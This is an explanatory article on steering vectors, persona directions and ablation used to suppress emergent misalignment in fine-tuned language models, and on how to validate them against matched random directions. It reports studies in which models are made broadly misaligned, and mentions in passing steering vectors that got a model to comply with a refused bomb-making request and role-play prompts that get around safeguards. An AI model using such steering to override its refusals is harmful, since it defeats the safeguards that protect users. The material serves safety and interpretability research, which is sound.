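# Steering vectors and persona directions for suppressing misaligned behaviour in language models, and their validation against random directions

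## How a direction is extracted from contrasting answers and used to change behaviour

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. If the vector corresponds to a character or trait the model can take on, such as recklessness, it is called a persona direction. Researchers usually start with texts in which a model behaves badly and matching texts in which it behaves well. The difference between the model's internal states on the two sets gives a direction. They then subtract this direction from the model's internal state, project it out, or use it to shape further training, hoping that the model will misbehave less. Almost any disturbance to a network can change its behaviour, so a good result is only weak evidence for the chosen direction until random directions have been tested too.

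### The residual stream

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps one long vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on a vector x as two additions:

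x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the residual stream, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer for each token. The values in this vector at any point are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. A researcher who adds another vector at a middle layer changes the stream in much the same way the layers do.

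*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model whose activation vectors have 5,120 coordinates. A single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large literature suggesting that concepts such as honesty correspond approximately to directions in the space of these vectors. The further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more of that concept is present.

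Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested part of this idea on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the concept from activations. A classifier given only the activation's direction, with its length divided out, did about as well as one given the full activation, while a classifier given only the length stayed near chance. The information is therefore in the activation's direction, though a single direction doesn't necessarily hold all of it.

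### From contrast pairs to a direction

A contrast pair is two texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, for instance a harmful and a benign answer to the same medical question. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used 50 such pairs to find misalignment directions in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ran each answer through the model and averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, which gave one vector per answer at each layer. Write aᵢ for the harmful answer's vector in pair i, and bᵢ for the benign one's. With N pairs, the difference-of-means direction is

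m = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

and dividing m by its length gives a direction of length one, v = m / ‖m‖.

An imaginary model with only three coordinates, and two contrast pairs, is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Harmful answer | Benign answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Mean | (3, 2.5, 2.5) | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1, 2) |

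Here m = (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The component of an activation along v is its dot product with v. This is 4.5 for the average harmful answer and 1.5 for the average benign one, and the difference of 3 is the length of m.

Why take the mean, rather than something cleverer? Suppose a single vector u has to carry every benign activation to its harmful partner, and write d for the difference within a pair. The average squared error splits into two parts:

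E‖d − u‖² = E‖d − E[d]‖² + ‖E[d] − u‖²

The first part doesn't depend on u, and the second is zero when u is the mean difference. Im and Li (2025) prove this in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* and compare the mean difference with vectors from principal component analysis and from a trained classifier. On multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours in Llama-7B-Chat, the mean difference gave the highest accuracy for all seven. For refusal it reached 90%, compared with 80% for the best alternative. However, the theorem concerns distances between activations and takes the pairs as given, so badly chosen pairs yield the optimal vector for the wrong contrast.

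### Adding the direction and taking it out

Steering adds a multiple c of the direction to an activation h:

h′ = h + c v

Ablation removes whatever component h has along v:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

In the toy model, the activation h = (3, 0, 3) has a component of 4 along v. Steering with c = −3 changes it to (1, −1, 1), with a component of 1, while ablation changes it to (1/3, −4/3, 1/3), with a component of 0. The activation h = (0, 3, 0) has a component of 1, which is already below the benign average of 1.5. The same steering lowers it to −2, and ablation lowers it to 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no correction. Ablation shifts each activation by the amount needed to bring its component to 0, so it moves benign answers below their normal average as well as lowering the harmful ones.

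If v points from benign to harmful, adding it with a negative c should suppress the harmful behaviour and a positive c should induce it. Ablation has no strength to set, and the sign of v doesn't matter because v and −v give the same result. Both methods require choosing layers and token positions. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at every token position but only at the layer it came from. They ablate at every layer and position so that no later layer can reintroduce the direction.

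The strength of steering depends on how large the coefficient is relative to the typical length of a model's activations, which differed by a factor of about 80 across the models that Nghiem and colleagues examined. A coefficient of 5 may therefore be very large in one model and negligible in another.

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. In the toy example, steering shortened (3, 0, 3) from 4.24 to 1.73. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the change in length affects fluency. At high steering strengths, allowing a modest increase in length lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

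Researchers usually choose the layer and token position by trial. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set. Being selected from many candidates gives such a vector an advantage over a single random vector.

Their study of refusal set the pattern for testing a direction. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating one direction made the models refuse harmful requests far less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Each test helps make up for a weakness in the other. Adding a vector might produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and removing one might break something on which many behaviours depend. When both work, with opposite effects, the direction is more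 likely to be part of the model's ordinary mechanism. Even then, the inference has limits. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two formulas to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but does not treat them as proof that refusal works through that direction.

### The same contrast in the weights

Steering leaves a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as they were. A gradient direction lives among the weights instead. For a prompt x and an answer y, the gradient ∇ log p(y | x) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises as that weight increases. Averaging the difference over contrast pairs gives

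G = (1/N) Σ [∇ log p(harmfulᵢ | xᵢ) − ∇ log p(benignᵢ | xᵢ)]

Moving the weights a small step along G makes the harmful answers more probable relative to the benign ones, and a small step the other way has the opposite effect. Each step changes the margin, which is the average log-probability of the harmful answers minus that of the benign answers. Nadaf uses such a margin as his main measure of misalignment, partly because it has a gradient and a judge's verdict does not. The margin can fall because harmful answers become less probable or because benign ones become more probable, and G alone does not separate these two effects.

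A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) simulates an attacker by taking a bounded step that lowers the model's loss on harmful data, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and uses the change to estimate how much progress a harmful update could make. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get a direction, and removes a scaled version of the largest differences from the original model. This direction reflects the whole fine-tuning run, while G describes only its first small step.

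One of Nadaf's measurements illustrates that gradients from real text have something in common, whatever the text is about. He compared the first training step on several datasets with the gradient of his misalignment margin. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat. The cosine for a random direction was about 0.000003. Insecure code would have looked like a strong and specific push towards misalignment if he had compared it only with the random direction.

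### Emergent misalignment and LoRA

Most of the models in this literature are misaligned because researchers made them so by fine-tuning, that is, by training a finished model further on a small dataset. The common method is LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction in the form of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, it holds about 26 million numbers. With rank r = 32, B is 5,120 × 32 and A is 32 × 5,120, so together they hold about 328,000 numbers, or 1.25% as many as W. The constant α scales the correction.

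Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the result in GPT-4o and extends it to incorrect advice in other fields, where subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

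### Scoring an answer

In Betley and colleagues' protocol, a second language model acts as the judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Some studies are stricter. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of 70, and by that standard 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) from their model trained on bad medical advice were misaligned.

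The coherence floor exists because a judge may give incoherent text a low alignment score, making a broken model look malicious. But the floor can also make a broken model look less misaligned. Nadaf added a misalignment-related vector to an untouched model at increasing strength. At the highest strength in his planned range, 98.1% of answers were coherent and 45.4% of all answers were misaligned. One step further, only 4.7% were coherent and the misalignment rate dropped to 5.4%. The model had not recovered, since 87.4% of the few coherent answers were misaligned.

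Even when a model is reasonably fluent, its misalignment rate depends on whether incoherent answers are included in the denominator. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences and collected 150 answers to each of 8 questions. Of the 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.88% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. An intervention that only turned a random half of the coherent answers into gibberish would leave 27 misaligned answers among 459 coherent ones. The rate among coherent answers would still be 5.88%, but the rate over all answers would fall to 2.25%. If a study of suppression reports only the rate over all answers, readers could mistake a loss of coherence for a reduction in misalignment.

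Smaller choices also change the measured rate of misalignment. Judges often give round scores, and for one model that Gupta and colleagues rescored, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. A model trained to give reckless financial advice will give it when someone asks how to make money quickly, which is narrow misbehaviour, so *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a misaligned answer only if it falls outside the training domain. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparison is between conditions within one study.

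### What an improvement could mean

The broad misalignment rate is the share of answers to unrelated questions that are misaligned yet coherent. Suppose it falls from 30% to 10% when a researcher subtracts a misalignment direction. The direction may represent the model's disposition to misbehave, as intended, or the misbehaviour may be so fragile that any change of the same size would have reduced it. The second explanation is plausible because unrelated changes readily raise the rate. Gupta and colleagues' training data on aesthetic preferences did so despite containing nothing harmful.

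The wording of the pairs may also explain the fall. In the toy model, the first coordinate might track harmful intent and the third a brash tone, because the harmful answers happened to be brasher. The direction v gives the two equal weight, so subtracting it would make the model calmer as well as less harmful, and a judge might score the answers higher for their calmer tone. Gupta and colleagues advise matching pairs on topic, length, tone and style, and Haseeb and Tahir concede that their direction may encode content or style along with misalignment.

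Nadaf has the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so that any difference in activations comes from the description. Even this does not isolate the trait completely. The resulting persona subspace, a small set of directions instead of one, overlapped with a style subspace at 0.182, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical and about 0.0016 is expected by chance.

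Steering with a random direction of the same size tests whether an arbitrary push would have worked as well. Because a random direction is not extracted from text, this test cannot rule out that the effect comes from incidental wording in the contrasting answers. The natural comparison for that is a placebo direction, extracted by the same procedure from pairs of answers unrelated to harm.

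## What a random direction tests, and how to draw one

To test whether an arbitrary direction would have worked as well as the extracted one, researchers steer the model along random directions and count how many match its effect. How informative the count is depends on how they draw the directions, how strongly they steer and how many directions they try.

### Drawing a direction

A random direction should be drawn so that no direction is more likely than any other. On a circle, for example, an arc of 36 degrees should receive a tenth of the draws wherever it lies. The Haar measure extends this idea to spheres in any number of dimensions and to rotations themselves. Turning everything by a fixed rotation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Mezzadri, in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, compares it to the uniform density on a finite interval. He adds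 that no such density exists on the whole real line, because a constant density over an infinite length cannot add up to one. A Haar draw therefore gives a direction but no length, and the researcher has to choose the length on other grounds.

To draw a Haar-random direction in d dimensions, take d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. The joint density of the d numbers is proportional to

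exp(−x₁²/2) × … × exp(−x_d²/2) = exp(−‖x‖²/2)

The right-hand side depends only on the vector's length, so every direction is equally likely, and dividing by the length doesn't change the direction. This property is specific to the normal distribution. If the coordinates were drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1, the vectors would fill a cube, whose corners are further from the centre than its faces. In two dimensions, a diagonal direction would be twice as likely as one along an axis.

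In the earlier three-coordinate toy model, suppose the three draws from the normal distribution are (0.6, −1.2, 0.4). Dividing this vector by its length, 1.4, gives the random direction u = (3/7, −6/7, 2/7). Its cosine with the extracted direction v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) is 4/21, or about 0.19.

A second way to draw a uniformly random direction is to apply a Haar-random rotation R (counting reflections as rotations) to any fixed unit vector w. For any fixed rotation Q, QR has the same distribution as R, so QRw has the same distribution as Rw. Rotation therefore leaves the distribution of Rw unchanged, and only the uniform distribution on the sphere has this property. In proofs, this lets one replace a random direction and a fixed target with a fixed direction and a random target.

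For interventions that remove a subspace of several dimensions, the control is a random subspace of the same rank k. To draw it, we fill a matrix of d rows and k columns with independent normal numbers and orthonormalise the columns. This means scaling the first column to length one, subtracting from the second its component along the first, scaling the result to length one, and so on. The columns then span a Haar-random subspace. This relies on a result proved in *Gaussian random projections of convex cones* (2022), that multiplying a fixed subspace by a Gaussian matrix gives the same distribution as applying a Haar-random rotation to it.

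Software usually orthonormalises with a QR routine, which factors the matrix into orthonormal columns Q and a triangular matrix R. Mezzadri generated 10,000 random matrices of size 50 × 50 with a standard routine and found that they did not follow the Haar measure, because the routine's conventions fix the signs of the columns. For real matrices, the fix is to reverse the sign of each column of Q whose diagonal entry in R is negative. The error is harmless for ablation, where the sign of a direction doesn't matter, but not for steering.

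### How close random directions come to anything else

Let w be any fixed unit vector, such as the extracted direction, and u a random one. Rotate the coordinates so that w lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then simply u₁, the first coordinate of u. Since u and −u are equally likely, u₁ has mean 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expectation, so

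E[u₁²] = 1/d

and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2014), in *Variable Metric Random Pursuit*, state the general form of this result, E[uuᵀ] = I/d, where I is the identity matrix.

In the toy model the standard deviation is 1/√3, about 0.58, so a cosine of 0.19 is not unusual. In a residual stream of 5,120 coordinates, the width of Nadaf's model, the standard deviation is 0.014, so even a cosine of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations from zero. Fewer than one random draw in a trillion would be that far from zero in either direction.

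That figure measures how surprising the cosine would be if one of the two directions were uniformly random, but directions extracted from text never are. Two directions extracted from text can easily share some general property of text, as Nadaf's misalignment gradient did with a training step on harmless chat, and we can't tell from a cosine far above chance which property they share.

A random subspace of rank k overlaps more with a fixed vector, on average, than a single random direction does. *Euclidean distance between Haar orthogonal and gaussian matrices* (2014) uses the swap described above, replacing the random subspace and fixed vector with the subspace spanned by the first k axes and a random unit vector. The share of the vector's squared length inside the subspace is u₁² + … + u_k², and each term averages 1/d, so the expected share is k/d. The share follows a Beta(k/2, (d−k)/2)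 distribution, which *A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (2020) derives from the same Gaussian construction.

With d = 5,120, a random subspace of k = 10 dimensions captures on average 0.20% of a fixed vector's squared length, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. With k = 100, the average is 1.95% and the standard deviation is 0.27 percentage points. A random subspace needs 512 dimensions to capture a tenth of the squared length on average.

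### Matching a steering vector

For steering, the obvious property to match is the length of the added vector. If the experiment adds −30v to every activation, where v has length one, the control adds 30u at the same layer and token positions, where u is a random vector of length one. If the random vector isn't normalised, the control's push will be about 72 times too large, because a raw Gaussian vector in 5,120 dimensions has a length of about 72.

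*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard design to test steering along a direction associated with factual correctness. Its controls are a normalised Gaussian vector and the part of that vector orthogonal to the extracted direction, normalised again. The second control removes any component along the direction under test, but a random vector in 5,120 dimensions has almost none to begin with. The cosine between the two controls is typically about 0.9999, so they are practically the same draw and count as one random direction.

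Equal pushes can still affect an activation's own length differently. Suppose an activation h has length 100 and a component of 30 along v. After adding −30v, its squared length is

10,000 − 2 × 30 × 30 + 900 = 9,100

so its length is about 95. A random direction has almost no component along h, so the middle term nearly vanishes, and adding 30u gives a squared length of about 10,900 and a length of about 104. The extracted vector shortens the activation and the random one lengthens it. Since Aparin and Gaintseva found that changes in length affect fluency, part of any difference between the two conditions may come from this. A careful experimenter can rescale both results to the original length and see whether the difference persists.

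*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) compared trained vectors with random vectors of the same length. Without using contrast pairs, Mack and Turner trained vectors of a fixed length on open Qwen models of 1.8 and 14 billion parameters to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, and then read what the models wrote. At a suitable length, some trained vectors produced fluent text of a quite different kind, while random vectors typically led the model only to rephrase its usual answer, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner also had the impression that no other length would work better for random vectors, which seemed to go from having no meaningful effect to producing gibberish, with no useful range in between.

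They call this a subjective impression and give no counts, though they include a random baseline in their notebooks. They explain it by the geometry above. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions, so a random one is unlikely to overlap much with any that the model uses. Other researchers, however, have found random vectors that make models comply with harmful requests more often, so this doesn't hold generally. If it did, almost any vector with a visible effect would pass a random-direction test.

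### Matching an ablation

Ablation has no coefficient to match, but a random unit vector is still an unfair control because ablating it usually removes very little of the activation. Ablating a unit vector u from an activation h removes the component of h along u, and the fraction of h's squared length removed is the squared cosine between them. For a random u in d dimensions, this fraction averages 1/d, or about 0.02% at d = 5,120. This holds for any fixed activation, however the activations are distributed.

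The same activation has length 100 and a component of 30 along the extracted direction v. Ablating v moves the activation by 30 and removes 900 of its 10,000 units of squared length, or 9%. Ablating a random direction moves it by about 1.4 and removes about 2 units.

Suppose ablating the extracted direction v lowers the misalignment rate from 30% to 10%, while ablating a random direction u leaves it at 30%. This is weak evidence that v is special, because ablating u removes almost none of the activation. The result would be the same if removing 9% of an activation in any direction lowered misalignment. Repeating the control with a hundred random directions doesn't help, because each removes almost nothing. For a null result to be stronger evidence, the control must remove about as much as ablating v does. If an unmatched random ablation does change the rate noticeably, sampling noise or a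 mistake in the code is more likely to be the cause than the direction.

Several methods bring the amounts closer, but each gives up something else. One replaces h with h − (h·v)u, which moves every activation exactly as far as the real ablation does, but in a random direction. This is steering with a strength that varies from token to token, and it does not remove a component of the activation as ablation does. In the example, it lengthens the activation to about 104, while the real ablation shortens it to 95.

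Another control is to ablate a random subspace large enough to remove 9% of the squared length on average, which takes about 460 dimensions. This matches the loss of length, but it shrinks nearly everything the model represents by about that much, whereas ablating v removes one direction entirely and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. A third option is to stop sampling from the Haar measure and draw control directions along which the model's activations are about as large as they are along v. Researchers can also choose controls by how much they disturb the model on unrelated text. None of these controls is uniquely correct, and a result that holds under two of them is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

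### How many random directions

Suppose the extracted direction reduces misalignment more than any of the random ones. The number of random ones determines how impressive this is. If the extracted direction were just another random draw, then among 19 random directions and the extracted one, each of the 20 would be equally likely to come out best. The extracted one would win by luck one time in 20. In general, with m random draws, of which b do at least as well as the extracted direction (these are the exceedances), the Monte Carlo p-value is

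p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

| Random directions drawn | p if none does as well | p if one does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With a single random vector, the best possible p-value is 0.5, however large the gap between the two results. The conventional 5% threshold requires at least 19 random vectors, and with exactly 19, none can match or exceed the extracted direction's effect. With 99, up to four can. Ties count as exceedances, which matters when several conditions reduce the measured rate to exactly zero.

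It may seem more natural to use b/m, the plain proportion of random draws that did as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this goes wrong. They were writing about genomics, where software often reported p-values of exactly zero because no random draw had matched the observed result, although no finite number of draws can justify a zero. The proportion b/m is an unbiased estimate of the true tail probability, but treating an estimate as if it were the exact value makes false positives more frequent. When there is no real effect, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so a test that rejects whenever b/m is at most α has a false-positive rate of

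(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ means mα rounded down. With 20 draws and α = 0.05 this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. With one draw it is 50%.

The 1s in the correct formula count the extracted direction as part of the comparison set. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that leaving it out inflates the error rate appreciably when there are only 25 to 100 draws, which is more than most steering experiments use. They also stress that such tests depend on how the comparison set is chosen. Their example is balanced permutations, an intuitively appealing scheme that uses only the shuffles of the data that look evenly mixed but produces too many false positives. Similarly, if researchers discard random vectors that turn the output into gibberish, the remaining ones are no longer Haar draws, and the p-value is defensible only if the researchers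 would have discarded the extracted vector had it done the same.

Searching over settings raises the same problem, since a vector picked as the best of many candidates, like Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector, has an advantage over random vectors tested at one fixed layer. The usual correction, testing each of 40 layers separately and dividing the threshold by 40, would require a p-value of 0.00125, and so at least 799 random directions. Giving every random direction the same search, by testing it at all 40 layers and keeping its best result, takes less compute. The steering vector's best result is then compared with m other best results, so the formula applies unchanged.

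### Draws, prompts and training seeds

Researchers often generate thousands of answers under one random vector and report a narrow confidence interval. The interval describes only that vector, although the question was about random vectors in general.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that random vectors of a certain length leave a model with misalignment rates that vary around 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from one vector to the next. Sampling a limited number of answers adds further error. If D is the number of vectors and n the number of answers per vector, the variance of the estimated average, in squared percentage points, is

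25/D + 2,100/(D × n)

where 2,100 is the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict at a rate of 30%. One vector with 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Increasing the number of answers to 10,000 only lowers it to 5.0, because the first term doesn't depend on n. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over 20 vectors, with 50 each, brings it down to 1.8. It also reveals how much the vectors differ, which no number of answers under a single vector can do. The measured rate for each vector is then noisier, so for the p-value the extracted vector should also be measured on 50 answers. Otherwise the random vectors would vary more than the extracted one simply because of their smaller samples.

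Prompts are a second source of variation. Answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to different questions, so 150 answers to each of 8 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 1,200 questions. The gap between Betley and colleagues' two sets of questions suggests that the choice of questions can also matter more than the intervention. Using the same questions for every direction removes much of this noise from the comparison, since a question that elicits misaligned answers does so in all conditions. Testing whether the result extends to other questions requires more questions rather than more vectors.

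The third source is the training of the misaligned model. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples among other things, gives a slightly different model, in which the extracted direction may work less well. Testing 99 random directions in one fine-tuned model can show with p = 0.01 that the extracted direction is unusual in that model, but not that it would be unusual after another training run. Phipson and Smyth's formula accounts only for the random draw of directions, so a study that reports a p-value must also report how many questions and training runs it used.

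The three are hardest to separate when researchers use a direction only during training. Each random direction then needs its own training run, so 19 draws take a lot of compute. If every run also has a new seed, a difference between two random directions may come from the seeds. Training several models with each direction would separate the direction's effect from the seed's, but would take several times the compute.

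### What the comparison can rule out

If an extracted direction clearly outperforms enough matched random ones, researchers can reject the claim that a push of the same size in any direction would work as well. But that claim is easy to reject in a high-dimensional space. Cho and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the information separating correct from incorrect answers was easiest to read in a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions. A random direction in 5,120 dimensions has on average 0.16% of its squared length in any given eight-dimensional subspace, so a random push of length 30 moves the activation by only about 1.2 within it. Any direction that lies mostly inside such a subspace therefore has a large advantage over random ones, whatever it represents.

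The comparison therefore cannot rule out that another meaningful direction would work equally well. Mack and Turner's vectors illustrate the difference. They trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single request for bomb-making instructions, which the unmodified model refuses. Most of the vectors only made the model rephrase its refusal, but four made it comply. With two of those four, the model gave real-world advice. Subtracting one of these two made the model refuse even a question about tying shoes, as expected of a direction involved in refusal.

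The other two worked differently, with one making the model answer as if the question were about Dungeons and Dragons and the other as if it were about Minecraft. Asked how to mine for diamonds, the model steered with the Minecraft vector gave instructions for crafting a pickaxe out of sticks and stones. Both vectors would overcome a refusal more effectively than the typical random vector of the same length, and a researcher who looked only at that result might well have labelled them harmfulness directions. Discovering that they concern games requires testing them on unrelated questions or comparing them with placebo directions.

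## Removing a shared misalignment direction from fine-tuned models

If different harmful datasets misalign a model in the same way, a direction extracted from one fine-tuned copy should also suppress misbehaviour in another. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, an open 48-layer model, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two copies on bad medical advice. One had 336 rank-32 LoRA adapters, covering every weight matrix in every layer, and gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. The other had nine rank-1 adapters and did so 11.25% of the time.

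In a rank-1 adapter, the matrices A and B shrink to single vectors a and b. For an input x, the adapter adds

α (a·x) b

to the output of the matrix it modifies. Soligo and colleagues put the nine adapters on the last matrix of the MLP in nine different layers, and this matrix writes straight into the residual stream. Each adapter therefore steers the model along a fixed vector b, with a strength that depends on the token. Training chooses both vectors.

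### Extraction and ablation

The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for every layer from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding a direction taken from the larger model to the same layer of the original chat model induced misalignment at layers 12 to 31, with up to 50% of answers misaligned in the central layers.

The ablation experiments used directions from the nine-adapter model. One method removed each layer's own direction from that layer. The other took the direction from layer 24, where steering had worked well, and removed it from every layer. A later experiment removed the layer-24 direction from larger models trained on bad medical advice and on reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

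| Fine-tuned model | Direction removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, nine rank-1 adapters | Each layer's own | 11.25% | 0% |
| Medical, nine rank-1 adapters | Layer 24's, at every layer | 11.25% | 1% |
| Extreme sports, 336 rank-32 adapters | Layer 24's from the nine-adapter medical model, at every layer | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The sports result is the most informative. The direction came from a model with different training data and far fewer adapters than the model it was tested on, so quirks of the tested model can't explain its effect.

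As a baseline, Soligo and colleagues ablated a random vector. They don't report how many they drew or whether they matched them to the extracted direction. Ablating an unmatched random vector removes almost nothing from the activation, so this baseline can't show whether ablating another prominent direction would have worked as well. The steering result partly fills this gap, since there is no obvious reason why steering with an arbitrary prominent direction would make half of a chat model's answers misaligned. Ablating a placebo direction at all 48 layers would have been a direct test.

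### An adapter that points elsewhere

Soligo and colleagues also trained a model with just one rank-1 adapter, so everything that fine-tuning changed in this model passes through the single vector b. Even so, b had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction v at the same layer. That is nearly three times the standard deviation expected by chance, so the two are probably related, but only 0.16% of b's squared length lies along v.

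One explanation is that both vectors share a component that matters for misalignment, but also contain much that doesn't. To test this, the researchers ablated v from b, which reduced misalignment by 30%. This is a large effect for so small a part of b, although most of the misalignment remained. Ablating v from the residual stream at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%, and ablating it at all layers reduced it by 98%.

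The gap between 30% and 76% has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write the stream after layer 24 as

h = h₀ + s b

where s b is the adapter's contribution and h₀ is everything else. Ablating v from b removes s (b·v) v. Ablating v from the stream removes that and also (h₀·v) v. If the adapter sits at layer 24, the computation that leads to h₀ uses only the original weights, so h₀ is what the unmodified chat model would compute from the same text. The additional reduction must therefore come from removing something that the adapter did not write there. It could be the chat model's own response to the misaligned text so far, or an offset that is present in all its activations. Ablation at this layer seems to work partly by compensating for the adapter, and only partly by undoing what it did.

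The other explanation is that later layers, which are nonlinear, can turn different inputs into similar outputs. Soligo and colleagues steered the model with b and v separately and compared the changes each caused in later layers. The cosine between these changes reached 0.42, significantly higher than for random vectors, which they call initial evidence of convergence. However, at a cosine of 0.42, about 82% of the squared length of each change is orthogonal to the other. Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because any two vectors that make a model write a similar kind of text may have similar downstream effects. Repeating the comparison with two vectors that both induce the same harmless style would show how much of the 0.42 is specific to misalignment.

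Calling v "the" misalignment direction is misleading, because two nearly orthogonal vectors at the same layer of the same model each induce misalignment. The experiments support the conclusion that misaligned and aligned answers differ along v, and that much of the misbehaviour depends on v, including misbehaviour that starts elsewhere.

The same method yields narrower directions. When Soligo and colleagues kept only answers about gender, medicine or finance, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one. Steering with the gender vector made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. The researchers caution that the vector may not represent sexism specifically, since it could combine general misalignment with the topic of gender.

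They also tried to divide the nine-adapter model into parts. Classifiers trained on the adapters' strengths suggested that six adapters handled misalignment in general and two handled medical misalignment. Steering with the six made 52% of answers misaligned, none of them about medicine. Steering with the two made 75% misaligned, and 7.7% of answers gave bad medical advice. The adapters do differ in topic, but the supposedly medical pair produced more misalignment overall than the supposedly general six, so the classifier results are a poor guide to an adapter's full effects.

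### A toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI found directions in GPT-4o without using contrast pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ d₀ + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here d₀ is a constant vector, the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions, and the fᵢ measure how active each direction is. The dictionary had 2.1 million entries, called latents, of which only 64 could be active for any one token. Because of this limit, each latent tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, so researchers can guess its meaning from the passages that activate it most.

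The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on harmful data and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, then adjusted the strength for the most promising so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten latents remained. The one with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play.

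Adding this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and it answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from models fine-tuned on insecure code or incorrect advice suppressed their misalignment. The researchers resampled incoherent answers and chose a steering strength that kept incoherence below a set limit, so incoherent answers can't explain the suppression.

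Harmful training may strengthen this latent because its direction helps the model predict bad advice. When they added the direction to the original model, without any training, the model predicted the answers better in every incorrect-advice dataset and worse in almost all the correct-advice datasets. Playing a toxic character is thus one way for a model to fit bad advice, but the model then also picks up the character's other behaviours.

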